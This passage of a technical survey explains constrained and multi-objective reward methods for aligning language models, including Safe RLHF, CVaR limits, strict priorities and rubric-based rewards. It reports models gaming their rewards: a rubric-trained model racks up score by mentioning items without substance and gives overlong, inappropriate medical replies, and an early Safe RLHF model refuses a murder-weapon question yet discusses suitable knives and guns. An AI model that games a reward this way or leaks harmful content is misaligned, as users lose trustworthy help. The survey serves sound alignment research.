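In that example each response has a cost of 0 or 1, so the average cost is the rate of reckless responses. When costs are graded, the average can hide severe harm. Suppose 99% of a model's responses have a cost of −1, meaning comfortably safe, and 1% have a cost of 50. The average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of 0.

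Like a weighted sum, a limit on average safety fails to select response C. If a developer maximises helpfulness and requires average safety of at least 0.4, a model that gives the unsafe response A 60% of the time and the useless response B 40% of the time meets the limit exactly. Its average helpfulness is 0.6, compared with 0.45 if it always gave C.

The multiplier can also be unstable, because under a weak KL penalty a small change in weight moves the model almost entirely from A to B. If the multiplier moves in large steps, it will overshoot and make the model far too cautious, then fall and overshoot again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses these oscillations with "optimistic" updates, which are based on a prediction of the next change in both the model and the multiplier.

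### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied constrained training to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most 0, but considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

Their cost model is trained to give unsafe responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost, whereas zero has no special meaning in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Crowdworkers marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and separately chose the more harmful response in each pair. The researchers trained the cost model on both kinds of label. When they used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost instead, harmlessness improved much less.

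The team put Alpaca-7B, an early open model, through three rounds of training. They collected new comparisons for each round and lowered the limit on average cost from 0 to −3 after the first. According to crowdworkers, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to beating the original model roughly 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

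These figures measure the effect of the whole process, including new data and prompts researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers. To isolate the effect of the changing multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained models on R − νC with seven fixed weights ν between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still preferred the responses from constrained training.

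If the multiplier converges, a fixed weight equal to its final value has the same optimum in theory, so the difference in results must have another cause. The best fixed weight may lie between those that were tried. Changing the weight during training may also lead the model along a better path in practice.

Even this method produced bad compromises along the way. After the first round, one model refused to recommend a murder weapon but then discussed which knives and guns would be suitable. The researchers describe such partly harmful refusals as an intermediate state in improving both objectives. The reply resembles the degenerate optimum of two conflicting energies, since it neither answers the question properly nor withholds the dangerous content.

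### Rewards with a target

Constraints can also stop a model from pursuing a reward too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how many words the model's reply shared with a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text metrics as a substitute for human judgement.

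As either reward rose, the evaluation score first improved and then fell. The researchers call the reward value where the score peaks a *proxy point*. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points. Limits set for one objective at a time can therefore be wrong for the combination.

Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to the base model while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. Each reward has a multiplier that is positive when the reward is too low, which pushes the reward up, and negative when it is too high, which pushes it down. An excess on one objective therefore cannot offset a shortfall on another.

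This method scored higher than PPO with a fixed weighted sum, even though the researchers used ten trial runs to choose the PPO weights, as many as they used to find the proxy points. It also held up better when training lasted three times as long. But the targets had to be accurate. Moving them 10% up or down lowered the final score, and so did using the separately estimated peaks. A variant that added upper limits to the weighted sum did worse than the best constrained methods, probably because its training was unstable.

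Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that finding the targets requires some access to the true measure of quality. They tested one small model with two simple rewards and no human ratings, so their results are better evidence for the mechanism than for its value in training a modern assistant.

### Limits on the worst responses

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a statistical weakness of Safe RLHF. A model may meet the limit on a sample of responses by luck, so the method requires high confidence that the true average cost is within the limit, though individual responses can still exceed it.

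A developer who worries about rare disasters can limit the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines CVaR for rewards as the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. In the example where 99% of responses have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50, the worst 5% have an average cost of 9.2. Requiring that average to be at most 0 would rule the model out, although its overall average cost is below 0.

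Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, developed a general version called RAD. They sort the costs of the trained model's responses and of the starting model's responses from lowest to highest, and compare them at each quantile q. The constraint is

∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_start(q) − Q_trained(q)) dq ≥ κ,

where Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, w(q) is the weight on that quantile and κ is the required improvement. Putting all the weight on the highest quantiles targets CVaR.

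The maximum in this formula ignores any quantile at which the trained model is worse. Suppose κ is 10 and training lowers costs by 12 at 90% of quantiles but raises them by 50 in the worst tenth. With equal weights the integral is 10.8, so the model passes, although its average cost has fallen by only 5.8. Chittepu and colleagues note that the intended guarantee holds only when no quantile gets worse. Weighting the tail solves much of this problem, since this model would score 0 if only the worst tenth counted.

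They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings and with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models throughout.

| Training | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially towards the worst responses | 96% |
| RAD, worst responses only (CVaR) | 97% |

The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but, as intended, a lower cost in the tail. The reward model also scored it as less helpful. The exponential version was about as helpful as Safe RLHF, so it looks like the better compromise.

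The cost model that scored these responses had also guided the training. A more independent test used HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The exponential version was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28% of prompts and more harmful on 20%, and they tied on the rest. The CVaR version's figures were 29% and 25%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Limiting the tail reduces the harms that the cost model detects, but the gain on unfamiliar prompts is modest.

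Other successors apply the constraint at different stages. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every model used during training to satisfy the constraint, not only the final one, which matters if people interact with the intermediate versions. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trades off reward against cost during generation.

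### Strict priorities

A *lexicographic* rule ranks responses by safety and uses helpfulness only to break ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter of a word only when the first letters match. It sounds like the opposite of a weighted sum, but *SPA* (2025) proves that the sum

u(y) = λ · safety(y) + helpfulness(y)

gives the same ranking if λ is large enough. Suppose both scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10. One point of safety must outweigh the largest possible difference in helpfulness, which is 9, so λ = 10 is enough. If safety scores can be arbitrarily close together, no finite weight works for every pair.

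On one set of test prompts, training with SPA raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's average harmlessness score from 7.95 to 9.42 and its helpfulness score from 7.16 to 8.37. On another set, both scores rose by less than 0.3. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered both scores on both sets. These comparisons support the training method as a whole, but they do not show that a strict priority works better than a moderate weight.

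When safety has strict priority and its score is finely graded, the harmless recipe with the highest safety score wins even if it is the least useful. A threshold avoids this. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes a simple baseline that relabels pairs of responses before training. If both responses are harmless, the more helpful one wins, and if only one is harmless, it wins. Llama 2's switching rule only approximates this ordering.

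*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a similar priority to *rubrics*, which are checklists of criteria written for a particular prompt. An AI judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. But the reward drops to 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly satisfied. Extra criteria therefore affect the reward only when an answer passes these checks, much as the conditioned length reward in the GDPO experiments counted only for correct answers.

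Thresholds of this kind produce odd results near the cutoff. A response that scores 0.9 on both of two essential criteria gets a total of zero, because both are only partly satisfied, while a response that scores 1 and 0.5 keeps its full weighted sum.

Taking the lowest score also prevents a high score from compensating for a low one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) does this with several reward estimates that share one network. These estimates measure the same quality, so the minimum guards against a mistaken high score. It also penalises disagreement between the estimates, which Bukharin and colleagues found to be almost unrelated to quality on ordinary responses. Taking the minimum across different objectives requires scores on a common scale. The best evidence for it is still the earlier molecule-editing experiment.

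### One judge for all the criteria

All these rules still begin with separate scores. A developer can instead show one judge the response and the full list of criteria and ask for a single verdict. The judge can consider interactions between criteria that no formula specifies. For example, it might excuse a missing detail in a reply to a casual question but not in advice about a drug dose.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in medicine and science. For each prompt, a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items, usually guided by a reference answer. In the *explicit* version, GPT-4o-mini checked each item separately, and the reward was a weighted average of the results. The weights were 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the *implicit* version, the same judge read the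 whole rubric and gave the response one score from 1 to 10.

The researchers used each reward to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The implicit version had the best results overall. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but say they may be brittle. The same judge model scored the medical test, so part of the implicit version's advantage could reflect the judge's biases.

The rubric mattered as well as the joint verdict. On 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, models trained on a judge's overall score achieved 23.9% when the judge had no rubric or reference answer, 31.7% when it had a reference answer, and 35.9% when it had a rubric based on such an answer. In a separate test, removing the labels that marked rubric items as essential or optional did not reduce the score, which was 37.2% with the labels and 38.8% without them.

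A later experiment changed the aggregation but kept the wording of every criterion the same. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the score on detailed HealthBench criteria of the kind used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. An AI judge not used in training scored both.

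| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

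Summing the separately learned objectives raised coverage but halved appropriateness. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the resulting model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case. Changing the weights or shortening the answers didn't help much. Using a single overall score recovered about 38% of the lost appropriateness and also improved coverage.

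Edits to the starting model's answers show why the sum went wrong. Adding a mention of a relevant item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When the same criteria were grouped, merely mentioning an item earned no reward.

If a group of criteria counts only when all of them hold, and the criteria are independent, the gain from meeting one criterion more often is proportional to the chance that the others all hold. For example, if a group has three criteria and the model meets each of the first two 90% of the time, raising its success on the third by 10 percentage points raises the group's success by 8.1 points. If the model meets each of the first two only 10% of the time, the same improvement adds 0.1 points, so it gains almost nothing by adding an easy remark to an otherwise bad answer to satisfy one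 criterion.

ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. The method still adds the groups' credit together. Merging all the groups into one left appropriateness unchanged at 36.9 but lowered coverage to 33.5. In about two thirds of the sampled sets of responses, every response then received the same reward, so GRPO could not learn from those sets.

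Even with joint judgement, every reinforcement learning method in the table left the model less appropriate than before training, and ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long as the starting model's. In science, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points. ProRubric recovered 7.5 of those points, while grouping the original criteria and asking for one overall score each recovered at most 3.2. In creative writing, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, so summing criteria is not harmful in every domain.

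People can find it harder to give one overall judgement than separate ones. Crowdworkers in a study by Dai and colleagues agreed 61.65% of the time on which of two responses was better overall, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness alone and 66.53% for safety alone. Training on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

### The cost of hidden trade-offs

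In the explicit version of Gunjal and colleagues' reward, the weights show that three optional items count for less than one essential item and four count for more. When a judge gives a single overall score instead, the weights are not stated. They may vary from prompt to prompt, and replacing the judge may change them without anyone noticing.

AI judges can disagree sharply about which answers are better. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges working without a rubric compared science answers from the starting model with answers from the model trained on the weighted sum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the starting model in 1.2% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. A developer who trained on either judge's overall verdict would adopt a view of good science writing that the other judge rejects.

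Controlled edits can reveal some of these trade-offs. A developer can remove a warning, add an unnecessary medical test or shorten an explanation, and record how much the score changes, as the researchers did with the medical answers before any training. But this reveals only the trade-offs that someone thinks to test. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) makes more of the scoring rule explicit. It scores criteria separately and uses a graph of their dependencies to reduce the credit a response gets for a step whose prerequisite it has missed.

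*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence when an AI judge gives graded scores. Suppose the judge gives 0.95 when a response meets the first criterion and 0.05 when it does not, but 0.6 and 0.4 for the second. Both verdicts are correct, but meeting the first criterion raises the total by 0.9 and meeting the second raises it by 0.2, so the first counts 4.5 times as much.
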